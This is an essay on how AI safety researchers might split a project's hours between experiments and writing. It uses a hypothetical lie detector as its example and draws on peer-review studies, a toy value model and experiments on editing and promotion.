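Writing a paper involves several kinds of work, though people in this debate often treat it as a single task. To make their work clear, our researchers would have to define an instructed lie, state the claim about models A and B, explain why anyone should care, and describe the method well enough for someone else to repeat it. An outsider needs all of this whether it appears in a post or a paper. For peer review, they would also have to remove their names, cut the text to nine pages, answer reviewers and review other people's papers.

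Any reader benefits from knowing what is new in a paper, and showing it takes writing and can also require experiments. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda describes a paper in which his team found that a single direction inside a language model controls whether it refuses a request. Other researchers had already found that models represent many concepts this way, and some had loosely tried to show it for refusal. His team therefore had to explain why its results were better. It could do so because its experiments had found much larger effects and covered more models, which also made the finding more useful to everyone.

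Reviewers can also want a kind of novelty that doesn't help other readers. Nanda would count both a large, careful replication of a shaky result and a well-run failure to replicate a popular paper as new contributions, but he finds that many reviewers would not. He thinks this pushes authors towards ambitious and shaky claims. The detector's failure on model C might be our team's most valuable result, yet a reviewer could easily call it a weakness and ask for a detector that works on all three models. If the team spends three weeks building one only for that reason, it should count those weeks as time spent on peer review.

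Academic custom adds some smaller burdens, such as citing the first paper to mention an idea when a later one explains it better, or citing loosely related work to avoid giving offence. Authors can skip most of this in a preprint, but they can't safely skip the search for earlier work, because duplication is the gap that most worried Manheim. One commenter under Krueger's post described LessWrong discussions that applied the theory of complex dynamics to language models as though nobody had done so before. A literature search would have caught this without peer review, and Nanda recommends asking a language model to do a quick one.

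A search won't find errors in the experiments, and it isn't clear that forum readers will either. One commenter on *Review AI alignment posts*, a LessWrong post about setting up a review process, said that forum comments rarely engage well with technical details and that typical commenters don't know enough machine learning to judge them. But a commenter with 23 years in academic psychology and neuroscience, replying to Byrnes's 2024 post *Some problematic aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia*, said the Alignment Forum avoids a surprising number of the problems with journals.

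Conference review is an unreliable check as well, since two groups of NeurIPS reviewers often reached different decisions on the same paper. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) describes the system across science as slow, costly and haphazard, though it notes that many scientists still see value in reviewing. If our researchers want someone to find their mistakes, they would do better to send the draft to two people who have built lie detectors and ask them to attack it. They might get useful comments within a week, though they would not get a publication to list on a CV.

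### Whether a good post makes a later paper cheap

Manheim said that many people write sub-par forum posts, and that if they aimed for more clarity, they could then reach the machine learning community with far less extra work. If so, a team could write a good post first, decide later whether to write a paper, and lose very little.

This is probably true of the prose and less true of the experiments. The researchers could reuse the claims, figures, definitions and most of the explanation from a clear post about the detector. They would still have to run the experiments that the post's readers didn't require, perhaps an ablation, a properly tuned rival model and a comparison on a dataset that other researchers use. These could take longer than the original experiments if the researchers have moved on to another project and stopped maintaining the old code. Manheim's own conversions, which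 needed a lot of rewriting and expansion, show that adapting existing work can still take a lot of work, though he didn't say how clear the originals were.

Two commenters suggested having specialists turn the best forum posts into proper papers, which they would do faster with practice. A specialist could take over the formatting, the citations and much of the text. But if a post has no strong baseline, the researchers would still have to provide one, which is the part of the job that takes the most work and the part they were trying to avoid. The arrangement would suit a post that already has all the evidence a paper needs.

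### Nanda's compromise

Nanda shares much of Byrnes's dislike of peer review. He finds academic papers frustrating to write and much prefers blog posts, and he thinks that in safety research, doing good work that people respect matters more than getting into conferences. He still helps the people he mentors submit to conferences. They spend most of the project doing the best science they can, and near the end they work out with him how to present it in the most conference-friendly way. Before uploading the paper to arXiv, they can undo any changes for reviewers that made it noticeably worse.

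The order protects against the worst case that Byrnes described, in which the venue determines the research question. It doesn't save writing time and may add some, since the team could end up with two versions of the paper. It works only if good science and a good submission need mostly the same experiments. For our team they mostly do, because a strong baseline would help an engineer deciding whether to install the detector as much as it would help a reviewer.

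Nanda treats beginners differently because they need the credential more. An established researcher can ignore conferences and still find readers and jobs, and Nanda says he is fortunate to be in that position. For someone starting out, a first-author paper at a top conference can meaningfully help their career, especially if it is one of their first two papers. Manheim makes nearly the same point about early-career researchers. This benefit goes mainly to the author, so it can justify a submission that adds nothing for readers. A fellow should probably count it openly as a career benefit, or they may convince themselves that the extra formatting is for the good of the field. By their third or fourth paper the benefit will have shrunk, and the same hours may be more valuable in research.

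Nanda also worries about what the paper format leaves out. Because a paper has to be rigorous and defensible, authors tend to discard the informal know-how they built up over months, such as the steps that made a difficult method work, the ways an experiment went wrong and how they noticed, an intuition they can't fully defend, or something they misunderstood for a long time. He suggests putting this in the first appendix or an accompanying blog post, where authors can be as informal as they like. For the lie detector, this page might warn that scores vary a lot when the prompts are short, and list three explanations for model C that the team tried and dropped. The researchers could write it in an afternoon, and it might save someone else a month of work.

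### Speed and company review since 2023

Krueger's position has gained some support since he wrote. A later review of his post on LessWrong said that the community had moved significantly towards academic publication over two years. The possible audience has also grown. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (December 2025), academics long regarded alignment as a fringe subject, but students now want to work on it and computer science departments take it more seriously.

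The article also reports a complaint like Manheim's from researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle text. They say many newcomers to interpretability don't engage with mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. A team that publishes only on forums is at more risk of this than it was in 2023, because there is more academic work to overlook. One reader commented on Transformer's article that even when the field addresses the public, its technical papers go out "in raw form". Officials also find these papers hard to read, and publishing them at conferences won't fix that.

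AI has been advancing faster, which makes delay more harmful. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. By the time a conference decides on a paper, the model the team studied may be out of date. This is a good argument against waiting for a conference before releasing a result, but a weaker one against writing a paper, because the team can post a preprint on the day it submits. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said in the same article that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference takes place.

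Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described a more radical position, in which someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel that there is no time to write. On that view, our team should skip the paper and give the detector to whoever can use it. Its users would still need the false positive rate and a warning about model C, so our team would still have to write the short note.

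Researchers inside AI companies also have to deal with internal review, which the 2023 debate hardly touched. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and few were about its correctness. Because blog posts were reviewed too, a shorter format would not have avoided the process.

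The former employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since few want to spend months on work they may not be able to release. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. The article says companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to tighten their rules around 2022, but the details come from former staff at one company, and other companies may review differently. Where review works like this, a researcher with an awkward result has a strong reason to stop at an internal note, even if outsiders would benefit from a paper. It would be sensible to ask before the project starts what the company is likely to approve.

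### What each reader requires

For the lie detector, the extra work for each kind of reader might look like this. Each reader in the first four rows also needs most of what is in the rows above, but policymakers need a separate document.

| Reader | Extra writing | Extra experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues on the same problem | Half a page with the scores, one plot and the known failures | A recheck of the main result |
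| Alignment researchers on a forum | A specific claim, definitions of unusual terms, a frank paragraph on model C | The main baseline, and a test of whether the detector only measures length |
| Machine learning researchers outside alignment | Motivation, background, earlier methods, full technical detail, usable code | Well-tuned versions of the standard methods, an ablation, enough models to support the claim |
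| Conference reviewers | A nine-page anonymous version, an explicit case for novelty, replies to reviews | A comparison with the closest earlier detector, and whatever reviewers reasonably request |
| Policymakers | One or two pages of plain conclusions, saying how sure the researchers are | Separate error rates for lies and honest answers, measured in conditions close to real use |

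## Calculating what one more hour is worth

A simple formula can show how the best split of a project's hours depends on compute, deadlines and readers. The model below is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its constants and different constants would give different hours. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on the order in which to tackle the parts of an uncertain project, similarly uses numbers that are "completely made up". Such an exercise can still show which conclusions depend on the particular numbers chosen.

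### Evidence multiplied by readers

Suppose the two researchers with the lie detector each work half time for twelve weeks, which gives them 480 hours between them. They spend x hours on experiments and w hours on writing. The value of the project is

V = E(x) × R(w), where E(x) = 1 − exp(−x/150) and R(w) = 1 − exp(−w/60).

E is how much the experiments would convince a sceptic who read about them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). R is the share of possible readers who get far enough into the write-up to understand the claim. Both curves rise quickly at first and then flatten. With these constants, every 104 hours of experiments halve the sceptic's remaining doubt, and every 42 hours of writing halve the share of possible readers who don't get that far.

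The two factors multiply because each is useless to outsiders without the other. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda makes the same assumption when he calls writing a major multiplier on the impact of research.

Suppose E is 0.8 and R is 0.5, so the project is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An hour that raised E by 0.01 would add 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, while an hour that raised R by 0.01 would add 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The same increase adds more value when it goes to the lower factor.

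In general, one more hour of experiments adds E′(x) × R(w), where E′ is the rate at which E is rising, and one more hour of writing adds E(x) × R′(w). Dividing both by E(x) × R(w) leaves E′/E for experiments and R′/R for writing. These are proportional gains, and the next hour should go wherever the proportional gain is larger. At the best split they are equal, since otherwise the team could do better by moving an hour from one activity to the other. For these curves, that means

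1 / [150 × (exp(x/150) − 1)] = 1 / [60 × (exp(w/60) − 1)].

With 480 hours to divide, the solution is about 307 hours of experiments and 173 of writing.

| Experiments (hours) | Writing (hours) | E | R | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 400 | 80 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 360 | 120 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 307 | 173 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 240 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
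| 40 | 440 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Any amount of writing between 120 and 240 hours gives a value within 5% of the best, so starting the draft a few days earlier or later matters little. Limiting the writing to 40 hours, a single working week, gives a value 44% below the best. At that point, one more hour of writing would raise the project's value by about 1.8%, nearly fifty times the 0.04% from one more hour of experiments.

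Giving the experiments too little time is even worse, as the last row shows. Few empirical teams make that mistake, though, because the writing comes last and earlier delays reduce the time left for it.

The best writing time is a little over a third of the project, which is close to Nanda's rule of a month in a twelve-week fellowship. This isn't evidence for his rule, because the best writing time would be well under a month if the second constant were 30 instead of 60.

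The best split also depends on the project's length. Writing gets 68 hours of a 160-hour project, or 43%, compared with 36% of a 480-hour one. In a short project, both curves are still steep, so neglecting either activity would lose a lot of value. The same constants are no use for a very long project, because they put the value at 0.98 after 960 well-divided hours, with almost nothing left to gain, and real research rarely runs out of things to find in that way.

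The constant of 60 hours depends on the readers. For colleagues who already know what an instructed lie is, 10 might be more realistic, and the best writing time falls to about 55 hours. For outsiders who need twice as much explanation, the constant becomes 120 and the best writing time rises to about 226 hours. A team can't work out when to start writing until it decides who its readers are, even if it knows everything about its experiments.

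### A published model that adds instead

The economist Glenn Ellison modelled a related choice in *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* (2002). In his model, a paper has two kinds of quality. The first, q, is the importance of its main ideas. The second, r, is everything that authors tend to improve in late drafts and revisions, including robustness checks, extensions, discussion of earlier work and clearer exposition. Each author divides one unit of time between q and r. A journal accepts the paper if αq + (1 − α)r reaches a threshold, where α is the weight that the field gives to ideas.

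In one worked example, ideas and revisions have equal weight and the journal accepts 30% of papers. Authors then do best by spending about 83% of their time on the main ideas. How they use the rest depends on how the ideas turned out. Those with the weakest ideas give up, since no revision could get the paper accepted, and those in the middle revise as much as they can. Those with the best ideas revise only enough to guarantee acceptance.

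The 83% doesn't apply to the lie detector, because r includes robustness checks, which a machine learning team would count as experiments. Clarity is also hard to assign to either q or r, because the working-paper abstract of *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* puts the clarity of the main ideas under q, but craftsmanship and polish under r.

Ellison adds the two qualities, so a brilliant idea can make up for a rough paper. Replacing the product E × R with the average of E and R barely changes the best split, which becomes about 304 hours of experiments and 176 of writing. But a split of 440 and 40 then loses 21% of the best value instead of 44%, so the warning against leaving too little time for writing is weaker if the qualities are added.

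Which version is more realistic depends on who is judging. A reviewer has to finish the paper and can credit a good idea despite bad prose, so their judgment is closer to adding. Someone browsing arXiv can close the tab, and then the evidence has no effect on them.

Authors in Ellison's model are also trying to get published, which isn't the same as informing readers. The field can settle on any value of α. If everyone expects referees to care mostly about revisions, authors will spend their time on revisions, and nothing in the system corrects them. Ellison used this to explain a change in economics, where the average *Econometrica* article grew from about 15 pages to 31 between 1975 and 1999, and the average time from first submission to final resubmission grew from 9 months to 26.

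His explanation for the drift starts with referees who think their own papers are slightly better than they are. They hold other papers to the standard they imagine their own had to meet, which is a little too high. Editors still have to fill the journal, so they accept some papers that fall short, and these tend to have weaker ideas and very thorough revisions. The referees conclude that revisions matter more than they had thought. If something similar happens at machine learning conferences, a team that copies the usual balance of a conference paper may be following a habit that nobody chose.

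### Slow compute and a fixed compute budget

Whether a team with little compute should spend more of its time writing depends on what kind of shortage it has.

Suppose the researchers rent slower chips, so that an hour of experimental work yields evidence half as fast. The constant in E rises from 150 to 300, and the best writing time falls from 173 hours to about 145. Experiments get more time despite being less productive because, after 307 hours on slow chips, E has reached only 0.64 instead of 0.87, which leaves more of the sceptic's doubt to remove. At that point, one more hour of experiments would raise the project's value by 0.19%, and one more hour of writing would raise it by 0.10%.

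On slow chips, the best split gives a value of 0.61 and the original split gives 0.60, so adjusting the split matters little. The slow chips cause the loss, and rearranging the timetable won't recover it.

Suppose the chips are fast but the budget covers only 200 hours of useful experimental time. Spending more hours on experiments wouldn't produce more evidence, so the researchers spend the other 280 hours writing. The project is then worth 0.73. It would already be worth 0.70 after 173 hours of writing, so the last 107 hours add only 0.03.

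Slow compute and capped compute therefore have opposite effects on writing time. Surveys can show how much compute alignment researchers have, but a team can't tell from a total in chip-hours which kind of shortage it faces. It has to ask whether another week of experimental work would still produce evidence, even if slowly, or whether it would have nothing left to run.

Many real shortages combine the two. If jobs wait in a queue for two days, the evidence arrives slowly, but the researchers can draft the introduction while they wait without taking time from experiments. For dividing a person's hours, a long queue works more like a cap, since it limits how much experimental work there is to do. The 145-hour answer applies when slowness takes up the researchers' own attention, such as when they repeatedly have to shrink models to fit into memory or restart crashed runs.

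### Counting readers' minutes

The model treats writing as a single activity. Nanda would divide the writing time equally between the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. He reasons that the number of people who read each part, multiplied by the time each one spends on it, is roughly the same for all four.

As an invented example, 1,000 people might read the detector paper's abstract for one minute each, 250 might read the introduction for four minutes, 200 might look at the figures for five, and 25 might spend forty minutes on the rest. Each part then gets 1,000 minutes of attention. An unclear sentence in the abstract slows down forty times as many readers as one in the methods section.

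He says he is only half joking, but taken literally, the rule would assign a quarter of 173 hours to a couple of hundred words. That is 43 hours, more than a working week. In a footnote he adds that the same logic applies to the title, though he hasn't worked out how to spend 20% of his time on one. Carlini reckons that a hundred people read a paper's title for every one who reads its content, yet he tells authors not to obsess over the title as long as it is accurate.

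The arithmetic measures where readers' attention goes, but a team deciding how to spend its next hour needs to know how much that hour would improve each part. Titles and abstracts are short, and after several rewrites there may be nothing left to fix. The methods section is long and has to be right in every detail for anyone to repeat the work. Nanda's rule is therefore most useful for correcting the usual habit of writing a long methods section first and leaving the abstract until the last evening. The rule also looks less extreme if the hours for the abstract include the time spent deciding what the claims are.

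*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay in the online journal *Distill*, makes a similar calculation. It describes a trade-off between the effort put into explaining an idea and the effort needed to understand it. The author explains the idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If a is the effort of explaining, b is the effort each reader spends and N is the number of readers, the total effort is a + bN. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in all, which the essay rounds to 30.

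On this accounting, another hour of explanation is worthwhile if it saves readers more than an hour in total. For Olah's posts, that is 1/28 of a second per reader. If 200 people read the detector paper, an extra hour has to save each of them 18 seconds, which a better caption could easily do. With 20 readers, it has to save each of them three minutes, and most edits won't save that much.

The sum leaves out some of the benefit of clear writing because it counts only the time saved by people who would have struggled through anyway. R in the model counts those who would have given up. The sum also treats an hour of the author's time as equal to an hour of a reader's, although the author gets none of the savings. Manheim described this gap between private effort and public benefit in the dispute over publishing, and here it gives authors a reason to stop polishing sooner than their readers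 would like.

Olah and Carter are mainly concerned with a whole field. When many researchers need to understand each other, each writes one explanation and has to read everyone else's. As the group grows, the reading becomes unmanageable and people retreat into narrower specialities. Olah and Carter call the accumulated explanations that nobody has written "research debt."

The essay also warns against assuming that explaining an idea takes little effort. A good explanation often changes the idea by finding a better abstraction or notation, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. This is more ambitious distillation than most teams attempt at the end of a project, and a 40-hour write-up won't produce it. But the warning suggests that for ideas that are new and hard to picture, the writing curve may flatten later than the 60-hour constant implies. A new score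 for a familiar kind of detector probably doesn't need this kind of distillation.

### Dividing the work between two people

So far, an hour has counted the same whoever works it. Suppose that in a week, one of the two researchers, Ana, can run six experiments or write three sections of the paper, while the other, Ben, can run two experiments or write two sections. The project needs twelve experiments and six sections.

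If Ana and Ben each do half the experiments and half the writing, Ana runs six experiments in one week and writes three sections in the next. Ben needs three weeks for his six experiments and another week and a half for his three sections. The project takes 4.5 weeks, and Ana is idle for more than half of it.

Ana is better at both jobs, but she gives up two experiments for every section she writes, while Ben gives up only one. Ben should therefore write. Ana runs all twelve experiments in two weeks while Ben writes four sections. They then write the last two sections together at a rate of five a week, which takes 0.4 weeks and brings the total to 2.4 weeks.

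Some of this saving comes from having whoever finishes first help the other. If the pair specialised the wrong way round, with Ana writing first and Ben running experiments, she would finish the six sections in two weeks while he ran four experiments. Together they would run the remaining eight in another week, for a total of three weeks. Giving each person the right job therefore saves about 0.6 of a week, and the help accounts for the rest.

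The calculation assumes that Ben can write sections before the results exist. He can probably draft the introduction, the background and most of the methods, which might well be four of the six sections. It also assumes that his sections are as good as Ana's, which is less certain.

A writer who did not do the work may miss its flaws. Ana might remember that some of model B's answers were cut off and that she dropped them from the test. Ben sees only the final plot and writes that the detector scores 90% on model B. His sentence is clear and matches the plot, but a reader would want to know about the missing answers. If Ana spends a day reading his draft, the project takes about 2.5 weeks instead of 2.4, a small delay for the chance to catch such an omission. A commenter on *Another call for EA distillers* similarly says that checking someone else's explanation is a smaller commitment for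 researchers than writing it.

The argument also applies to hiring a writer from outside the project. *Call For Distillers*, a post from the AI Alignment Forum, says that many technical alignment researchers explain their work badly, and that even for those who explain it well, writing a good explanation delays the next result. The post's writer took about two months to publish one piece of mathematics after working out the rough version, mostly because explaining it was so much work. That delay is a good reason to look for people who specialize in explaining research.

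But Olah and Carter say that researchers can't hand distillation to less skilled non-experts, because it needs as much creativity and understanding as new research. A hired writer who produces sections quickly and gives up no experiments may still be the wrong choice if Ana has to explain the whole project to them first. If explaining it takes more of her time than writing would, the writer no longer has a comparative advantage. This will often be the case for a three-month project, unless the writer joins early enough to watch the experiments.

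### Missing experiments and false claims

The formula assumes that writing has no effect on the evidence, but supervisors repeatedly report that drafts reveal missing experiments. If so, some writing hours raise E as well as R, and their timing matters.

Suppose that without an outline, a quarter of the experimental hours go to runs that support no claim. Only 230 of the team's 307 experimental hours are then useful, and the project is worth 0.74 instead of 0.82. The researchers could have prevented this by spending a few of their 173 writing hours in week three. The loss is larger than the loss from writing for 120 hours instead of 173, so with these numbers the timing of the first draft matters more than a moderate error in total writing time.

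The essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends starting with whichever task gives the most information per unit of time, since discovering a failure early saves the work that would have followed. In one example, an easy task takes half an hour and has a 90% chance of success, a hard task takes four hours and has a 40% chance, and both must succeed. Starting with the easy task saves 24 minutes on average, because one time in ten it fails and the researcher can skip the four-hour task, while starting with the hard task saves an average of 18 minutes.

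That answer assumes that failure becomes apparent only at the end of a task. If it could become apparent at any moment, the hard task would be slightly better. More broadly, the essay advises finding a quick test of each part before completing any of them.

An outline can often show whether the planned experiments are the right ones. If researchers are about to begin 60 hours of runs, and a two-hour outline has a one-in-four chance of showing that the claim needs different runs, writing the outline first saves 15 hours on average. They would have to write the outline anyway. The length check on the detector should likewise come before 100 hours of drafting, because it takes an afternoon and could invalidate the main claim.

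The formula also leaves out harm. E measures how convinced a sceptic would be, but a sceptic can be convinced of a false claim, and then more readers mean more harm. Suppose each reader who believes a true claim gains 1 unit of value, while each who believes a false one loses 5, because they build on it or install a detector that only measures the length of an answer. If the claim has a 10% chance of being false, the average value per reader is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. At 20%, it is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so every hour spent reaching more readers does harm on average.

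With these numbers, another hour of writing has negative expected value once the chance that the claim is wrong exceeds one in six. The rule about proportional gains then no longer applies, and the next hour should go to checking the claim or narrowing it until it is safer. Readers may not spot the error, because a clear explanation makes a false claim easier to believe as well as easier to examine. Even careful, clearly written claims in interpretability have later needed revising.

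### When another project is worth more

Each hour spent on this paper also takes an hour from the next one. In the capped-compute case, the last 107 hours of writing added only 0.03 to the project's value. If the team had a second project that needed little compute and followed the original curves, the same 107 hours would produce a small finished result worth about 0.18.

Carlini takes this reasoning to an extreme. A few papers matter far more than the rest, so he argues that a researcher who is 90% of the way through a mediocre paper should drop it if the chance to write one a hundred times more important comes along. When the language model GPT-2 came out, he abandoned several interesting papers to study it. He no longer remembers what they were, and thinks he should have switched earlier and more completely.

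His example needs one adjustment, because an unpublished paper is worth almost nothing to readers until it is finished. Suppose each paper takes 480 hours and the mediocre one needs 48 more. If its value is 1, those 48 hours deliver all of it. The same 48 hours would complete a tenth of the better paper, which is worth 100, so they would contribute 10. Switching is better only if the new paper is more than ten times as important as the old one, which it easily is here.

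New projects can also fail, and Carlini says he starts perhaps five times as many papers as he finishes. If the better paper has a one-in-five chance of working out, the 48 hours contribute 2 on average instead of 10, and the break-even point rises to fifty times as important. This somewhat undervalues the new project, since he tries to find failures early and most wouldn't take the full 480 hours.

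The researcher can do both papers. Finishing the old one takes 48 hours and delays the new one by about a week. That delay is the only loss unless someone else is close to the same idea or a fellowship is about to end. A short post with the old paper's main result might take two days and recover much of the paper's value.

Carlini warns that judging a paper's impact before it is done is remarkably hard, and that a new idea always sounds more exciting than one a researcher has worked on for months. A large survey gives some idea of how well authors judge their own papers. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked people who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank their submissions by quality, then counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of the papers.

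Citations were as uneven as Carlini's argument requires. Half the papers received about four or fewer, the average was nearly 15, and the most cited received 979. Authors could partly predict which of their papers would be cited more. Their top-ranked papers averaged 20 citations, twice as many as their bottom-ranked ones, and the rankings predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors.

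The difference was much smaller for a typical paper. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those ranked first and 6 for those ranked last, so a few very successful papers account for most of the doubling. Five of the 22 most successful papers were ones their authors had ranked last. These authors were also judging finished papers, which is easier than comparing a nearly finished paper with a new idea. Citations are a rough measure of importance, particularly for alignment work whose main users may never write a paper.

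Su and colleagues support both Carlini's premise that some papers matter a hundred times more than others and his warning that authors can't reliably say which. To justify abandoning a paper with a week of work left, a team would need to see that a new idea matters ten or fifty times more. That might be obvious when a new kind of model arrives, but for most new ideas it isn't, and the better bet is to finish the paper, or at least the post.

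## Experiments and citation studies on how much clear writing matters

A team that decides to finish its paper still has to guess how much another day of editing will help. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) came closest to measuring this in *Writing matters*. They improved the writing in 30 economics papers without changing the results, then compared economists' opinions of the original and edited versions. Feld is an economist, and Lines and Ross work for a New Zealand firm that makes documents easier to read.

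### Thirty papers, edited and unedited

Twenty-two PhD students supplied the papers, which they had worked on for eight months on average. Only four of the students were native English speakers. Two professional editors worked on each paper, one on the structure and the other on the sentences, and the student then checked that the meaning had not changed.

The editors polished the writing, concentrating on the title, abstract and introduction. They followed a guideline, which Feld and colleagues excerpt in the working-paper version. The abstract had to give the question, how the author answered it and the main findings. Each paragraph had to stick to one idea, and each table's title had to make sense by itself.

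Thirty economists, all with experience as referees, then judged ten papers each, five in the original version and five in the edited one. Nobody saw both versions of the same paper. The economists didn't know that some of the papers had been edited, and only six guessed that the study was about writing. The median economist spent four and a half minutes on each paper.

| Economists' judgement | Original papers | Effect of editing | Approximate 95% range |
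|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, in standard deviations | – | +0.20 | 0.01 to 0.40 |
| Chance of accepting the paper for a general conference | 59% | +8.4 points | 3 to 14 |
| Chance that a good journal will publish it | 33% | +4.1 points | 0 to 8 |
| Chance of rejecting it without sending it to referees | 48% | −5.1 points | −12 to +2 |

The effect on quality is 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The ranges, calculated from the standard errors in the paper, are wide. Editing almost certainly helped with the conference question, but the gain could be anything from barely noticeable to very large.

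Eighteen writing experts also rated the papers, and scored the edited versions 0.6 standard deviations higher on writing. The gain in perceived academic quality was about a third as large.

Badly written papers seem to have gained more from editing. When Feld and colleagues split the papers into two halves by the quality of the original writing, editing raised the chance of conference acceptance by 11 points in the worse half and 6 points in the better half. With 15 papers in each half, a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The difference is much clearer in the writing experts' ratings, which editing raised by a full standard deviation in the worse half and by less than a fifth of one in the better half.

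The economists were answering a survey, not choosing papers for a conference, and they can't have checked much of the evidence in under five minutes. Their task was much closer to browsing arXiv than to reviewing for NeurIPS, where reviewers have to read the whole paper. The guideline also told editors to remove unnecessary hedging, such as "fairly" and "I would argue", while keeping any qualification that readers needed. Some of the gain may therefore have come from papers sounding more confident. Our two researchers would want to be careful about that, since a claim about their lie detector may be false without the word "usually".

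The firm that employs Lines and Ross received about NZ$250 per paper for the editing, and Feld sometimes freelances as an editor, so all three had some reason to hope for a positive result. They registered the experiment in advance and released the data. The only earlier experiment of this kind that they found, by J. Scott Armstrong in 1980, had the opposite result: experts thought less of management papers with easier prose. But Armstrong used four papers, rewrote only their conclusions and did the editing himself, so the newer result deserves much more weight.

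### What an hour of editing bought

The two editors spent a total of six hours on each paper. On average, each hour raised the chance of conference acceptance by 1.4 percentage points and expected journal publication by 0.7 points. The conference gain per hour was 1.9 points for the badly written half of the papers and about 1 point for the better half. Allowing for the uncertainty in the overall estimate, an hour of editing raised the chance of conference acceptance by between half a point and a little over two points.

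These figures are averages over six hours. The first hour, spent editing an abstract that left out the main finding, probably helped more than the sixth. The figures also exclude the time students spent answering the editors' questions. If that took three hours, the conference gain falls to 0.9 points per hour of editor and student time combined.

Still, six hours is little more than 1% of a 480-hour project. Six hours of experiments would be as useful only if they also raised the paper's chances by eight percentage points. Running the missing baseline for the lie detector might do that, because many reviewers would reject the paper without it. The effect of extra experiments is a guess, though, because Feld and colleagues didn't test a third version of each paper with six more hours of analysis.

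Their editors were not economists and didn't usually work on academic papers, so Olah and Carter's warning that researchers can't hand distillation to non-experts doesn't seem to apply to polishing a paper. Someone who understands the project has to choose the claims, but an outsider can notice that the abstract omits the result. At NZ$250 a paper, each extra percentage point of conference acceptance cost about NZ$30, which is cheap for a team whose members are busy with experiments.

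### When two committees judge the same paper

Conference reviewers read more carefully than the economists in Feld's study, but they often disagree with each other. In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They revisited the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43. So each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. With so few acceptances, this estimate is rough, and the true share could be from 38% to a little over 60%. The committees agreed on 74% of all decisions, compared with the 64% expected if both had chosen at random.

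NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the process had run a second time. Decisions were about as arbitrary as in the earlier experiment, although the field had grown enormously in between.

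Cortes and Lawrence's statistical model of the 2014 scores separates the part of a score that all reviewers of a paper share from the part that reflects one reviewer's taste. The two parts have almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27 on the ten-point scale. This suggests that effort spent on reviewers is not wasted if it produces an improvement they all notice.

Suppose three reviewers score each paper, the conference accepts the top 23%, and better writing raises every reviewer's score by 0.3 points. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the same relative gain as in the economics experiment. In the model, a borderline paper's chance of acceptance rises from 50% to 68%, an average submission's from 7% to 15%, and a strong paper's from 94% to 98%. Better writing would help borderline papers most, and those are the papers whose outcomes authors can least predict.

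Running an experiment because a single reviewer might want it is a much worse use of time. If one reviewer in ten cares whether the lie detector works in Portuguese, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three reviewers will. The team could spend a week on Portuguese and most likely find that no reviewer wanted it. It makes more sense to save such experiments until the reviews arrive, as long as the experiments fit into the time for replies.

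A rejection is also weak evidence that a paper needs more work. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 of them in other venues, many of them highly regarded. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no detectable correlation with later citations (0.05). The best predictor of citations was reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews (0.25). The two committees' confidence also tended to match on the same paper, so it partly reflected the paper itself. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that it reflected the paper's clarity, since reviewers feel more confident when they can follow a paper.

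That may be right, but a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), and the topic's popularity could explain it just as well. A paper on a fashionable topic gets reviewers who know the subject, and later gets more citations because more people work on it. The 2014 form asked reviewers to discuss clarity in their comments but not to score it, so nobody can check which explanation is better.

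### Promotion trials

Some of the time for the write-up could go to promoting the paper. In almost every field studied, papers shared more on Twitter (now X) are also cited more. Good papers might attract both shares and citations, so several groups have run trials in which they promoted randomly chosen papers.

*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most careful experiments on promoting papers. Eleven life scientists with large followings each tweeted ten randomly chosen papers from a journal in their field, and another 440 papers from the same journals and months served as controls. In the five journals that supplied download data, the tweeted papers were downloaded 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after. Three years later, the tweeted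 papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

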